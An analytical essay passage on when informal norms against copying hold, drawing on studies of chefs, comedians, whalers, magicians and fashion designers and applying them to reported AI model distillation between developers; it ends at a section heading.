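The chefs' main worry about punishing someone was that other chefs would see the punishment itself as bad behaviour, though in theory a community should approve when a member punishes a breach. Severe breaches, especially copying a signature dish, sometimes made them too angry to care. Di Stefano, King and Verona (2015), in *Sanctioning in the Wild*, conclude that instinct and calculation both play a part.

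Together, the two papers suggest that a famous chef has the best opportunity to cheat, because colleagues tell him more and are less likely to punish him if he misuses what they share. They may be right to trust him, since a chef known for original cooking has less need to steal. But in that case, much of his restraint comes from self-interest rather than the norm.

The researchers also found that chefs avoid situations where they might have to punish someone. Chefs whose inclination to punish was above the median were 18.2% less willing to share. Some of the apparent compliance may therefore come from chefs who never gave their colleagues anything to copy. AI developers who hide their models' reasoning traces have made a similar choice, and their customers, like the chefs' colleagues, learn less as a result.

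Chefs who work near each other can easily watch one another, but they are also likely to compete for the same diners. Di Stefano, King and Verona (2017), in *Too Many Cooks Spoil the Broth?*, found that chefs share more with nearby colleagues because they expect those colleagues to follow the norms. The benefit of being able to watch a colleague seems to outweigh the danger of helping a competitor.

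One advantage of the experiments over the French survey is that researchers can vary a single detail of a scenario, such as the offender's reputation, and see whether the answer changes. Real requests differ in many ways at once. But the chefs were still only saying what they would do, and they gave up nothing by punishing an imaginary colleague. Todesco gives the number of completed surveys in the punishment study as 534, which is 21.1% of 2,529, so the first two papers seem to draw on the same mailing and are probably not independent.

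### How comedians deal with a stolen joke

American stand-up comedians have more legal protection than chefs, since copyright covers jokes that are written down or recorded, but they rarely use it. *There's No Free Laugh (Anymore)* (Oliar and Sprigman, 2008) found no copyright suits between rival comedians. A joke typically sold for $50 to $200, while a copyright lawyer charged $150 to $1,000 an hour. A comedian who sued would also have to prove that the rival had copied the joke rather than thought of it independently. One group of comedians trying to form a guild hired a lawyer to advise them on joke theft. The lawyer told them that relying on copyright was futile, and the guild soon disbanded.

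Oliar and Sprigman interviewed nineteen working comedians by telephone and promised them anonymity. They picked about half at random from a list on Comedy Central's website and found the others through a MySpace group and personal contacts. They do not claim that the nineteen were representative of the country's working comedians, who numbered perhaps 3,000. But the interviewees largely agreed with one another, and their accounts matched what comedians had written and said in public.

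Comedians find out about theft by watching each other work. A club may put eight or ten of them on the same bill, and they often stay for the other acts. Many perform several nights a week, so they learn much of each other's material. A comedian who recognises a friend's joke in someone else's act will report it, so the friend doesn't have to be there to find out.

A comedian who thinks someone has stolen a joke usually starts by talking to the other person. She points out the similarities, explains how long she has been telling the joke, and may name people who heard it. Often the other comedian agrees to drop it. Several interviewees admitted that they had absorbed someone else's joke without realising it. If the two decide they thought of it independently, they may agree to tell it on different nights or in different parts of the country. Sometimes one gives it up because the other tells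 it better or needs it more.

If talking fails, the wronged comedian tells other comedians and tries to turn them against the thief. This hurts the thief professionally as well as socially, because comedians recommend one another for jobs. The wronged comedian may then refuse to appear on a bill with the thief, and friends may do the same. Clubs have trouble booking someone several other acts won't work with. Booking agents, many of them former comedians, may also stop taking the thief's calls.

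Some responses are more inventive. One interviewee discovered that another comedian had performed ten minutes of his act, word for word, at a club in Akron, Ohio. The interviewee spoke to the owner, then went on stage, told the audience what had happened and performed the same ten minutes. The club fired the other comedian. Some clubs flashed a light when a known thief walked in, so that the performer on stage could switch to old material.

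Violence is rare. None of the nineteen interviewees had taken part in or seen any, though many had heard stories. The comedian George Lopez accused a rival, Carlos Mencia, of using thirteen minutes of his material in a television special, and boasted on the radio in 2005 of slamming him against a wall and punching him. Oliar and Sprigman found no sign that Mencia or any other victim of such an attack had gone to the police, and some interviewees had some sympathy for the attackers.

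### Ideas as well as words

Bill Cosby's 1983 album *Himself* includes a routine about a father who teaches his small son to play football. The boy becomes a star at school and college, scores on national television, turns to the camera and says hello to his mother. In 2006 Mencia told a story about a father who trains his son as a quarterback and moves to another city to get him into a better high school. The son wins the Super Bowl and tells the camera that he loves his mother.

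Mencia did not repeat any of Cosby's phrases, and he denied ever seeing the routine. The comedians Oliar and Sprigman interviewed all thought he had stolen it. A court might have disagreed, because copyright protects the expression of an idea but not the idea itself. Oliar and Sprigman thought a reasonable jury could find either that Mencia had taken only the idea of an ungrateful son or that he had also taken enough of Cosby's plot to infringe. Cosby, who had admitted to once using some of George Carlin's material, took no action.

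Comedians allow each other much less freedom with ideas. One interviewee said that anyone may joke about people having sex in a church, but a comedian who adds a priest catching them owns that idea. Ownership also never expires, whereas copyright ends seventy years after the author's death.

Comedians' rules are otherwise simpler than copyright. When two comedians write a joke together, the one who thought of the premise owns all of it unless they agree otherwise, while copyright law would make them joint owners. When two comedians independently write similar jokes, the first to tell the joke on television keeps it. Someone who buys a joke, usually without a written contract, owns it outright, and the writer may not even be allowed to say they wrote it. Oliar and Sprigman think the rules are this crude because comedians have no court to sort out complicated claims, so everyone has to be able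 to tell whose joke it is.

The comedians' rule fits distillation better than the chefs' rule does. A student model answers in its own words and may combine what it learned from several teachers, so a ban on exact copies like the chefs' would permit most distillation. A norm against distillation has to protect something less tangible than the text of the answers, as the comedians' norm does.

### Innocent comedians and famous thieves

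A rule that covers ideas makes it easier to accuse innocent people. Between 2004 and 2006, four comedians, including Mencia and Lopez, told versions of a joke that responds to a proposed wall to keep Mexicans out of the United States by asking who is going to build it. One of them, Ari Shaffir, said that Mencia had heard him perform the joke and taken it. Mencia denied it. Immigration was in the news, so any of the four could have thought of the joke independently.

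Comedians have no neutral judge to settle disputes over copied jokes and no way to appeal. One interviewee said he lost a great deal of respect because of a single public accusation, although he had a tape proving that he had told the joke first. Robin Williams said he had sometimes used other people's lines by accident while improvising, and he paid comedians who complained, sometimes well above the going rate. He was still known for taking jokes, and he stayed away from comedy clubs because he was tired of the looks other comedians gave him. Oliar and Sprigman suggest that the system may punish too much in cases like his.

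Informal punishment may also be too weak. Many interviewees said they could do little when the thief was more popular than the victim. If a comedian refuses to share a bill with a star, the club may simply book the star. Audiences do not help much, because most people come to drink and laugh and do not care who wrote the jokes, though some interviewees thought 10 to 20% did.

The comedian Joe Rogan tried to reach those people in February 2007, when he spotted Mencia in the audience at the Comedy Store in Los Angeles and insulted him from the stage. Mencia came up to defend himself, and they had a long public argument. By September 2008, recordings of the dispute had more than two million views online. Most of the comedians who joined in took Rogan's side, but others thought he should have kept the matter among comedians.

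No one knows how much theft the system prevents. Interviewees insisted that theft was uncommon and that a few known offenders were responsible for the persistent cases, yet Oliar and Sprigman found scores of pairs of jokes similar enough that theft was a reasonable possibility. They say that comedy is flourishing and that, without more data, they have no reason to think the norms work badly. But comedy might flourish even with a lot of theft. Comedians copied one another freely in the vaudeville era, but too much else has changed since then to credit the norms with the whole difference.

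The most useful comparison comes from a footnote in which Oliar and Sprigman report hearing that theft was more common on cruise ships and at corporate events, where other comedians are less likely to be watching. This is hearsay, and comedians who work on cruise ships may differ in other ways from those who work in clubs. Still, we would expect this pattern if comedians refrain from stealing partly because they think they will get caught.

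### A joke writer goes to court

In 2015 a freelance comedy writer, Robert Alexander Kaseberg, sued the television host Conan O'Brien and his writing staff over five jokes. Kaseberg had posted his versions on his blog and Twitter, and similar ones had appeared on O'Brien's show within days. He had first contacted O'Brien's writers, as a stand-up comedian might. He also offered to work for them. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Kaseberg v. Conaco, LLC* (2017), he said they first ignored the offer and later responded with hostility.

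Kaseberg had few of a club comedian's other options. He could not refuse to share a bill with O'Brien, because they did not share one, and O'Brien did not depend on his goodwill. But he could sue defendants with money, including the companies behind the show.

In 2017 the federal court in San Diego held that two-line jokes like Kaseberg's get only "thin" copyright protection, because the first line states a fact from the news, which nobody owns, and the number of funny ways to finish is limited. O'Brien's version had to be "virtually identical" to infringe. The court threw out the claim over one joke because emails showed that a member of O'Brien's staff had submitted it before Kaseberg posted his. It also threw out the claim over a joke about a university that had cancelled its football programme. Kaseberg had the Oakland Raiders ask whether a team could really do that, while O'Brien had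 New York Jets fans ask it. A comedian might well call that theft, but the court did not find the two jokes virtually identical.

The court let the claims over the other three jokes go forward. Kaseberg's expert had estimated a less than one in ten thousand chance that O'Brien's staff wrote all the disputed jokes independently. That estimate depends heavily on how often comedy writers think alike. In WVTF's *Conan O'Brien Settles Joke Theft Lawsuit* (2019), the law professor Aaron Perzanowski says that if a hundred comedy writers read the same newspaper, many will come up with the same jokes. O'Brien recalled that he, David Letterman and Jay Leno had once all told the same joke about Dan Quayle on the same night.

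O'Brien denied the theft but accepted the norm against it. He wrote that, "short of murder", stealing material was the worst thing anyone could accuse a comedian of, and that he would have fired any writer he thought had done it. After a four-year dispute over a handful of two-line jokes, he settled in May 2019, about three weeks before the trial. Neither side disclosed the terms.

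## When does an informal rule against copying hold, and when does it fail?

An informal rule against copying depends on whether the two sides need each other, whether people find out about the copying, and whether anyone besides the victim does something about it. Two comedians who work the same clubs can each damage the other's career, but outside court Kaseberg could do little to O'Brien, who needed nothing from him.

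### Whalers and other close-knit groups

In *A Hypothesis of Wealth-Maximizing Norms*, Ellickson (1989) predicts that close-knit groups will develop norms that maximize their members' total wealth. He calls a group close-knit when its members' continuing relationships give each of them enough power and information to keep the others in line.

His evidence comes from whaling in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Two ships often had a claim to the same whale, because one had harpooned it and lost it before the other caught it. A single whale could be worth more than $2,000, roughly three times what an American family earned in a year. Whalers developed their own rules for these disputes, without any written by a government or trade association. Off Greenland, where the British hunted slow and docile right whales, a whale belonged to a ship for as long as a line connected them. Sperm whales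 were more likely to break a line or capsize a boat. Crews that hunted them tended to give the whale to the ship that had harpooned it first, provided that ship kept up the chase.

Ellickson found no whaling fishery that awarded the whale to the first ship with a reasonable prospect of catching it. Such a rule would have rewarded good work early in the hunt, but captains would have argued about what was reasonable. A rule based on whether a line was attached to the whale avoided this problem because anyone could see the line.

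Whaling captains knew one another, even though their ships sailed every ocean. Nantucket was home to more than half of the New England fleet in 1774, and New Bedford to half of all American whaling ships in 1857. Crews that met at sea stopped to visit, trade supplies and pass on letters, so gossip about a captain's conduct could reach his home port. When the industry declined, American whalers took more disputes to court. Ellickson suggests they no longer expected their relationships to last, though he calls this only a "scrap of evidence".

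The historian Robert Deal (2011), in *The Judicial Invention of Property Norms*, agrees with Ellickson that whalemen usually settled their disputes without violence or courts, but denies that widely accepted rules were the reason. He argues that captains negotiated, and that a shared sense of honourable behaviour kept the negotiations civil. If Deal is right, a close-knit group can manage with vaguer rules than Ellickson thought, as long as its members want to stay on good terms.

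Comedians are less close-knit than whalers, and many will never meet. Oliar and Sprigman borrow the term "intermediate-knit" for such a group, in which strangers deal with one another, but among people they know. A comedian may never have met the person whose joke she steals, but somebody at the club probably has. A norm can therefore work in a trade much larger than a whaling port if news travels well enough.

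### What a copier stands to lose

Suppose that copying brings a member of a group a single gain, *g*. The others find out with probability *p*. If they do, they permanently cut the copier off from something worth *v* a year, such as job recommendations or shared secrets. People care less about next year's benefits than about this year's, partly because they may have left the trade by then. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value today of one unit of benefit a year from now. The copier's total loss, *L*, is then

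$$L = v\delta + v\delta^2 + v\delta^3 + \dots = \frac{v\delta}{1-\delta}$$

and a member who cares only about these gains and losses will comply if

$$g < p \times L$$

In an invented example, copying brings a gain of 100 and the group can withhold 20 a year. If δ is 0.8, *L* is 80, which is less than the gain, so copying is still worthwhile even if the group is certain to find out. If δ is 0.9, *L* rises to 180, and the group can deter copying if it has a better than 56% chance of discovering it. At 0.95, a chance of about 26% is enough. Small changes in how long people expect to need one another can therefore make a large difference to whether the group can deter copying. This also fits Ellickson's whalers, since a dying industry lowers δ.

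The calculation assumes that everyone joins the boycott. If only half the group does, and the copier loses only half the benefit, then *L* falls from 180 to 90 and copying pays again. It also assumes that the group never punishes the innocent. Suppose it wrongly punishes an honest member with probability *q*. Honesty then protects people less, and the condition becomes

$$g < (p - q) \times L$$

If *q*, the chance of punishing an innocent person, is 0.1 and δ is 0.9, the group has to catch about 66% of copiers instead of 56%. The comedian who lost his colleagues' respect despite having a tape that proved his innocence was wrongly punished in this way. If such cases are common, other comedians have less reason to avoid copying.

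The model does not describe the many people who refrain from copying because they would be ashamed to do it, but it does help explain who is likely to ignore a norm. According to *Norms-Based Intellectual Property Systems*, members with very high status often conform less, and so do low-status members who are not committed to staying. A high-status member may already have everything the group can offer, which makes *v* small. Someone about to leave has a low δ.

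### Why bystanders have to punish

A victim acting alone can seldom withhold enough cooperation to deter anyone. The Maghribi traders, medieval merchants who hired agents in distant ports, solved this problem with a norm against employing any agent who had cheated one of them. But it isn't obvious why a trader would follow this norm when it might mean turning away a capable agent who had never harmed him.

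In *The Evolution of Norms*, Bendor and Swistak (2001) use a mathematical model to explain when an informal rule holds. Members of a group meet repeatedly in pairs, and each chooses whether to help the other. If both help, each gets 3 points. If neither does, each gets 1. If only one helps, the helper gets 0 and the other gets 5. Over time, members imitate the strategies that have done well.

Suppose almost everyone plays tit for tat, helping at first and then doing whatever the partner did last time. A few people are more tolerant and retaliate only after two refusals in a row. As long as everyone helps, nobody can tell these players apart. Then a newcomer refuses to help in the first round and plays tit for tat afterwards. An ordinary tit-for-tat player retaliates, the newcomer retaliates in turn, and the two alternate between 0 and 5 points, an average of 2.5. A tolerant player overlooks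 the first refusal and gets 3 points in every later round. People notice that tolerant players score higher and imitate them, until hardly anyone retaliates after a single refusal.

Bendor and Swistak prove that when the future matters enough, no fixed strategy that depends only on how a partner has treated you is stable under every way people might adjust their behaviour. To be stable in this sense, a strategy has to take account of how the partner treats others.

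In one strategy that works for enforcing an informal rule, everyone starts as a friend and stays one only by helping all friends and refusing to help any foe. A bystander who goes on dealing with a cheat becomes a foe too, and so does anyone who goes on dealing with that bystander. This gives bystanders a selfish reason to punish cheats. Each person only needs to remember who is currently in good standing. A stable norm can also readmit offenders once their punishment has wiped out what they gained.

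The theory requires colleagues to think badly of anyone who fails to punish a rule-breaker, but real groups often fall short of this. The Italian chefs worried that colleagues would think badly of them for punishing someone.

### How many violators can a norm survive?

Even a norm that everyone enforces can collapse if too many people break it at once. With the payoffs above, Bendor and Swistak calculate that at least two-thirds of the group must follow the norm for it to be secure against any mix of violators. The reasoning is fairly simple. Let *f* be the fraction who follow it. In the long run, a follower gets 3 points from each other follower and 1 from each violator. A violator gets only 1 from each follower, because followers refuse to help. In the worst case for the norm, though, the violator gets 5 from each of the other violators by exploiting them. Followers do at least as well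 when

$$3f + (1-f) \ge f + 5(1-f)$$

which gives *f* ≥ 2/3. A lone cheat soon runs out of people to deal with. A large number of cheats can deal with one another, and the boycott hurts them less.

The one-third limit on violators depends on the payoffs, and it rises when a group gains more from cooperating. If helping each other were worth 4 points instead of 3, the same calculation would put the limit at about 43%.

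An informal rule can hold even if news of a violation arrives late, as long as members still care enough about the future when it does. But the news has to be accurate and reach nearly everyone. Bendor and Swistak expect informal enforcement to become brittle as communities grow and monitoring gets harder, and they suspect that large, complex societies need formal institutions. They think their model best suits small communities with efficient gossip. They also prove that bad norms can be stable, so a norm's survival doesn't show that it benefits the group. However, norms that produce more cooperation can withstand more violators.

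### Vaudeville, where everyone copied

American comedians did not always condemn joke theft. In vaudeville, the variety theatre that flourished until about 1930, Oliar and Sprigman found copying everywhere and no significant sign of a norm against it. The comedian George Burns recalled a theatre manager in North Dakota who posted a list of about a hundred jokes that performers had already used there and must not repeat. The performers wrote the jokes down and used them at their next booking. Competing labels released exact imitations of *Cohen on the Telephone*, the first comedy record to sell more than a million copies, and Oliar and Sprigman found no lawsuits over them.

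Comedians kept taking each other's jokes after vaudeville ended. Milton Berle, a star of radio and early television, was famous for it and joked about it himself. He once said that the previous act was so funny he had dropped his pencil.

The model helps explain why vaudeville comedians put up with this. They toured different circuits and seldom shared a bill, so they were unlikely to discover a theft. Their jokes about mothers-in-law and ethnic stereotypes were so similar that theft was hard to prove. Theft also did limited harm, because the author of a stolen joke could tell it in another part of the country. The companies that ran the theatres booked performers centrally and could keep similar acts apart. And when most performers copy, the few who object have nobody to help them enforce a boycott.

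Radio and television made joke theft more harmful, since a single broadcast could make a joke stale across the whole country. From the late 1950s, Mort Sahl, Lenny Bruce and others began to perform longer routines in their own voices and from their own points of view. This material was easier to recognise and sounded odd in someone else's act. Comedians who wrote for themselves also had more to protect. Oliar and Sprigman date the norm against stealing to the 1960s. They think the norm and the new style encouraged each other, but do not claim that either caused the other.

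They also credit the national circuit of comedy clubs with making theft easier to notice. But that circuit developed in the 1970s and 1980s, too late to explain how the norm began. It probably made an existing norm easier to enforce.

### Magicians and the outsider

A magician can lose more from a leak than a chef can, because a trick loses its mystery once the audience knows how it works. The law offers little help. The Laboratorium's *IP Policy Is Tricky* (2007) explains that copyright protects a magician's patter but not the idea behind the trick, and that a patent requires the inventor to disclose the method. Jacob Loshin's *Secrets Revealed* argues that magicians protect their inventions with norms instead. According to Reason's *Magic Trade Tricks*, these norms encourage magicians to share some techniques with each other but not with the public.

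Magicians' norms against copying can work well against someone who depends on magicians. *Intellectual Property Among Magicians* (Salmon, 2007) quotes an example from Loshin. The magician Walter Zaney Blaney complained that an English company was selling a copy of his illusion, and the company's owner replied that no court in the world could stop him. Blaney told his friends in the Magic Circle, a magicians' society in London. Word spread, and the company went bankrupt. We have only Blaney's word that the gossip caused this, but it is plausible, because a company that sells illusions needs magicians to buy them.

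In 1938 the magician Horace Goldin sued the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds over advertisements that revealed one way to saw a woman in half. A federal court eventually dismissed the case, according to the reference site Sources, and Goldin gave up patenting his methods. Magicians could not punish the company themselves because they had nothing it wanted, so *v* in the model was zero.

Even among magicians, the norms have limits. *The Effects of Exposure on the Ecology of the Magic Industry* (Sherlock, 2015) describes professional organisations with ethical codes against exposure, but also considers magic secrets a vulnerable resource that abuse depletes. Magicians do not all agree about what counts as abuse. In focus groups described in the University of Exeter's *Magicians don't mind sharing the secrets behind tricks*, some thought it was fine to reveal a secret during a performance if the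 trick on stage used a different method. The norms also do not seem to prevent theft reliably. The World (2013) reported that magicians whose tricks had been stolen had little legal recourse, and called the situation "a kind of magical Wild West".

### Fashion, where copying may help

American copyright does not cover the cut of a dress, and designers copy one another constantly. Raustiala and Sprigman (2019) argue in *When Are IP Rights Necessary* that this copying helps the industry. People buy new designs partly for status. Copies turn a design into a trend, which reassures cautious buyers. But as more people wear the design, it loses its appeal to the most fashionable customers, who want something new. Copying therefore makes designs go out of fashion sooner and creates demand for the next ones.

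If that is right, the lack of a strong norm in fashion is not a failure, because designers as a group would lose by enforcing one. Copying can still hurt individual designers. Two critics, the law professors Scott Hemphill and Jeannie Suk, distinguish designs that follow a trend from close copies of a particular garment, which they think do real damage, especially to young designers without famous labels. Rochelle Dreyfuss, another law professor, objected that the original argument neglected trademarks, since a fashion house can lose control of a design and still profit from its name. Sprigman (2023), in *Are Negative Spaces Likely to be Fragile*, largely accepts this and describes fashion as an industry with a little intellectual property protection rather than none.

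The argument depends on customers losing interest in a product once too many people have it. Few people reject a drug or software for that reason.

### What happens when the stakes rise

Jokes and recipes are cheap to create compared with drugs and blockbuster films. Raustiala and Sprigman warn that informal norms might be "wholly insufficient" in industries where innovation is extremely expensive. Copiers gain more when they avoid higher development costs, but the benefits of colleagues' goodwill may not grow nearly as much. This is a serious worry for AI because a frontier model costs far more to develop than a joke or recipe.

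American newspapers once had a norm against copying from papers that came out at the same time. A morning paper could take stories from the previous evening's papers, and an evening paper could take them from that morning's. Sprigman recounts the view that the norm broke down in the First World War, when readers wanted news immediately and copying became more tempting. The Associated Press then went to court, and in 1918 the Supreme Court recognised a right to stop competitors from copying its news. Dreyfuss argues instead that newspapers had relied on expensive private telegraph networks to stay ahead of competitors, and needed to own the news itself when distribution became cheaper. In both accounts, a change outside the group upset an arrangement that had worked for years.

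Nineteenth-century American book publishers are a closer precedent for AI developers, because they were competing companies rather than individual artists. American law let them reprint most foreign books without paying. Under a custom called trade courtesy, they left each foreign book to the publisher that got to it first, and they often paid the author anyway. Raustiala and Sprigman think foreign authors earned substantial sums this way. But in the 1870s, cheap reprint houses, which had little need for the established publishers' goodwill, began to ignore the custom and undercut the publishers that followed it.

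### Does the law strengthen a norm or replace it?

People who settle a dispute out of court may still be thinking about what a court would do. Richman's *Norms and Law* distinguishes such settlements from cases in which a group enforces its rules by shunning people and the law plays no real part. Better laws should help when people bargain with a possible lawsuit in mind. Their effect is harder to predict when a group relies on shunning, because victims might sue instead of asking their colleagues for help, and the colleagues might leave punishment to the courts.

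Whaling is the best example of law supporting a norm. In the dozen or so reported British and American cases about who owned a whale, Ellickson found that judges deferred to any custom the whalers could prove. A captain who broke the custom could therefore expect to lose in court as well as lose standing among other whalers.

A law against copying can have little effect by itself. Sprigman points out in *Some Positive Thoughts about IP's Negative Space* that European law forbids copying most fashion designs, but the industry largely ignores the law.

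Oliar and Sprigman worry that stronger copyright in jokes might erode comedians' norm against stealing them. They contrast comedy with popular music, where song owners have strong legal rights and people copy the songs anyway. The comparison is weak because most people who copy songs are listeners, not musicians. Their guess about how stronger copyright might change comedy is more persuasive. Clubs and booking agents could become liable for stolen jokes and would need to check who owned the material. Large companies could handle that risk more easily than small clubs, so comedy might come to resemble the film industry. The norm would then weaken because comedians would depend less on one another.

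None of these cases shows a law destroying a norm that had been working, but they don't test this directly. A law is most likely to help if it adopts a rule the group already accepts and leaves members with reasons to enforce it themselves.

### Did scholars study only the successes?

Scholars describe creative fields that get by with little intellectual property law as the law's "negative space". They have studied chefs, comedians, magicians, tattoo artists, roller derby skaters and jam band fans, among others. Most of these fields are thriving, which is partly why they interested scholars. Sprigman admits that the early work had an "evangelizing aspect".

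It is risky to conclude from these studies that informal norms usually work, because they may miss the failures. If a norm collapses, people may go to court, as the newspapers did, and the field no longer looks like an example of managing without law. If a norm never forms, interviewers may have nothing to ask about. A fair estimate of how often norms succeed would require a list of trades chosen without knowing whether their norms held, which these studies do not provide. Sprigman also co-wrote the leading studies of both comedy and fashion, so the evidence is less independent than the number of publications suggests.

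The cases are more useful for comparing conditions than for estimating how often such rules succeed, because the comparisons do not depend on how many successful trades scholars chose to write about. For example, comedians before and after 1960 worked in the same trade under much the same copyright law, and magicians had far more power over a dealer in illusions than over a tobacco company.

### A checklist

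Theory and cases together suggest six conditions for an informal rule against copying:

1. **A clear shared rule.** Members can usually tell whether someone has broken it without asking a judge.
2. **Provable breaches.** The evidence convinces people who have no stake in the dispute, and it rarely points to someone innocent.
3. **Something valuable to withhold.** Copiers expect to need it for years and cannot easily get it elsewhere.
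4. **Willing third-party punishers.** People whom the copying did not hurt will join in, even at some cost to themselves.
5. **Few violators.** There are too few copiers to do without everyone else.
6. **A rule seen as fair.** Members believe that a copier has done something wrong, and that the people complaining are entitled to complain.

Fairness is the condition with the weakest evidence. Bendor and Swistak's model does not require it, because people punish violators for fear of being treated as foes if they don't. But few real groups punish members for failing to punish, so they rely on members who are angry enough to do it voluntarily. Members are less likely to be angry if the victim has treated others unfairly. Milton Berle was known for taking other comedians' jokes, so they probably would not have been angry if someone had taken his.

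A group can be weak on one condition and make up for it on another. If exclusion would ruin a copier, even a modest chance of discovery may be enough to deter it. But evidence doesn't help a group that has nothing to withhold from the offender. Everyone knew that R.J. Reynolds had revealed the magicians' secret, because the company printed it in its own advertisements, but the magicians had nothing to withhold from it.

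## Do AI developers refrain from distilling one another?

Many AI developers do distill one another's models. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs, but Lambert writes in Interconnects that providers have seldom enforced this. People who build open models used to worry that the companies would cut them off for doing research with GPT or Claude, or for publishing the models' outputs. Lambert knows of only one prominent case before the recent accusations against Chinese developers in which a provider restricted a company's accounts. He thinks most startups and research groups have very likely distilled something from Claude, GPT or Gemini, but this is an informed guess. Lambert builds open models himself, so he knows the field well but also has an interest in the practice seeming normal.

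Some developers publicly disclose which models they learned from. Ai2 does this for Olmo, and Nvidia publishes the data from the later stages of Nemotron's training. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that the American startup Thinking Machines trained the base of its Inkling model independently, but began fine-tuning it on examples written by Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Developers who expected contempt from their peers would probably not disclose this. Their openness suggests that version 1 of the norm, which forbids all training on a rival's outputs, has little influence on them.

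### Musk's "partly"

The best evidence that a large American developer has distilled a rival's closed model is Elon Musk's testimony on 30 April 2026 in his lawsuit against OpenAI. OpenAI's lawyer asked whether Musk's AI company, xAI, had ever distilled OpenAI's technology. Musk replied, "Generally AI companies distill other AI companies." The lawyer asked whether that was a yes, and Musk said, "Partly."

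Musk's admission that xAI had "partly" learned from OpenAI, the company he was suing, is more credible than his claim that everybody does it. He gained nothing from the admission, whereas the claim made it less embarrassing. But "partly" could mean that xAI trained its main models on millions of GPT's answers, or that one team used a few thousand in a side project.

Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) describes distillation as common but "less and less accepted". This is a journalist's impression, and its example is the US government's accusation against China, which is weak evidence of how American developers judge one another.

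### What Anthropic has counted

There are far more figures for Chinese developers. Of the 16 million exchanges in its February 2026 report, Anthropic attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. DeepSeek's total was less than a fifth of the 800,000 worked answers it used to train small models from its own R1, though DeepSeek used some of the exchanges to have Claude grade answers, and grades can be useful in smaller numbers.

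In June, Anthropic wrote to American lawmakers about Alibaba. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, reports that the letter accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) raised the number of accused developers to seven and gave much higher counts:

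| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | none | 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | none | 400,000 in 20 days |
| MiniMax | 13 million | accused, no count |
| SenseTime | none | accused, no count |

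The columns do not measure growth precisely, because the periods differ and Alibaba's total overlaps with the one in the June letter. Anthropic also improved its detection during the year and may have caught campaigns it would have missed before. But the February accusations at least did not stop DeepSeek, whose 12.1 million exchanges in July averaged more than 860,000 a day, over five times its entire February total.

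Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so these companies accessed it covertly, mostly through resellers who hold accounts under false identities. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly also forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and kept the answers for training. SenseTime bought other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. This may not breach version 3, the rule against false identities and bypassing restrictions.

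Anthropic's two closest competitors, Google and OpenAI, make similar complaints. Both said in February that Chinese companies were harvesting their models in coordinated campaigns, according to Uren. OpenAI had been complaining about this since early 2025, and *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that it accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation in September 2026. Three accusers are more convincing than one, but these three are not fully independent, because they exchange information about suspicious accounts and would all benefit if the government acted against Chinese rivals.

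We also cannot tell from these figures whether Chinese developers distil more than American ones. A Chinese laboratory has to disguise itself to use Claude at all, and Anthropic looks for such disguises. But an American startup can collect Claude's answers for training through its own account, and at moderate volume it looks like an ordinary customer.

### Six companies in a government advisory

NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), released on 8 September, officially accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. It said the Chinese government was likely aware.

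The advisory's boldest claim is that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy, not just a supplement. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But the number of requests a company sends to Claude does not show how much of its model's ability came from the answers. To know that, the agencies would also need to know what else went into training. An American official similarly told Reuters that Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had mattered too.

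Some of the advisory's dates are puzzling. It says that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled a list of American models to train R1 and V3. R1 came out in January 2025, but the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August. DeepSeek later updated both models, so the agencies may have had newer versions in mind. But the list also includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did not release until the end of September 2025.

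The agencies' list of models that Moonshot used includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released under a permissive licence. Training on it would break version 1 of the norm but no other version, unless the student copied dangerous abilities without safeguards. By including it, the agencies treat an ordinary use of an open model as part of a malicious campaign.

### What Chinese researchers publish

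A developer that uses false accounts may be ashamed of distilling, or it may have no other way to get access. Published research helps distinguish these explanations, because researchers don't have to describe their training data. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents and found many that openly described training on American models' outputs (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026).

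In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translating them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to further train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, which they refined and scored before training smaller Qwen models on it. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan reported using GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents. The plans helped train a smaller model to organise such teams' work. A separate Reuters review, published in AsiaOne as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found similar practices among military researchers.

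These projects are tiny compared with the campaigns Anthropic describes, and a university might argue that it was not building a competitor. Alibaba could hardly argue that, since Qwen competes directly with GPT. Yet its researchers said where the data came from, which a comedian who used rivals' jokes would not do. They evidently did not expect to lose their colleagues' respect.

The Jiao Tong researchers' one misgiving was that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs. They were warning about harm to the developers who distill, not claiming that distillation wrongs the developers whose models are distilled.

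In the documents, the government encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper and easier to use in manufacturing, but does not tell companies to distil American models. This somewhat supports the advisory's claim about official awareness, since a government that promotes distillation probably knows where the strongest teacher models are. The documents do not show that Beijing directed any of the campaigns.

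### Denial and defence

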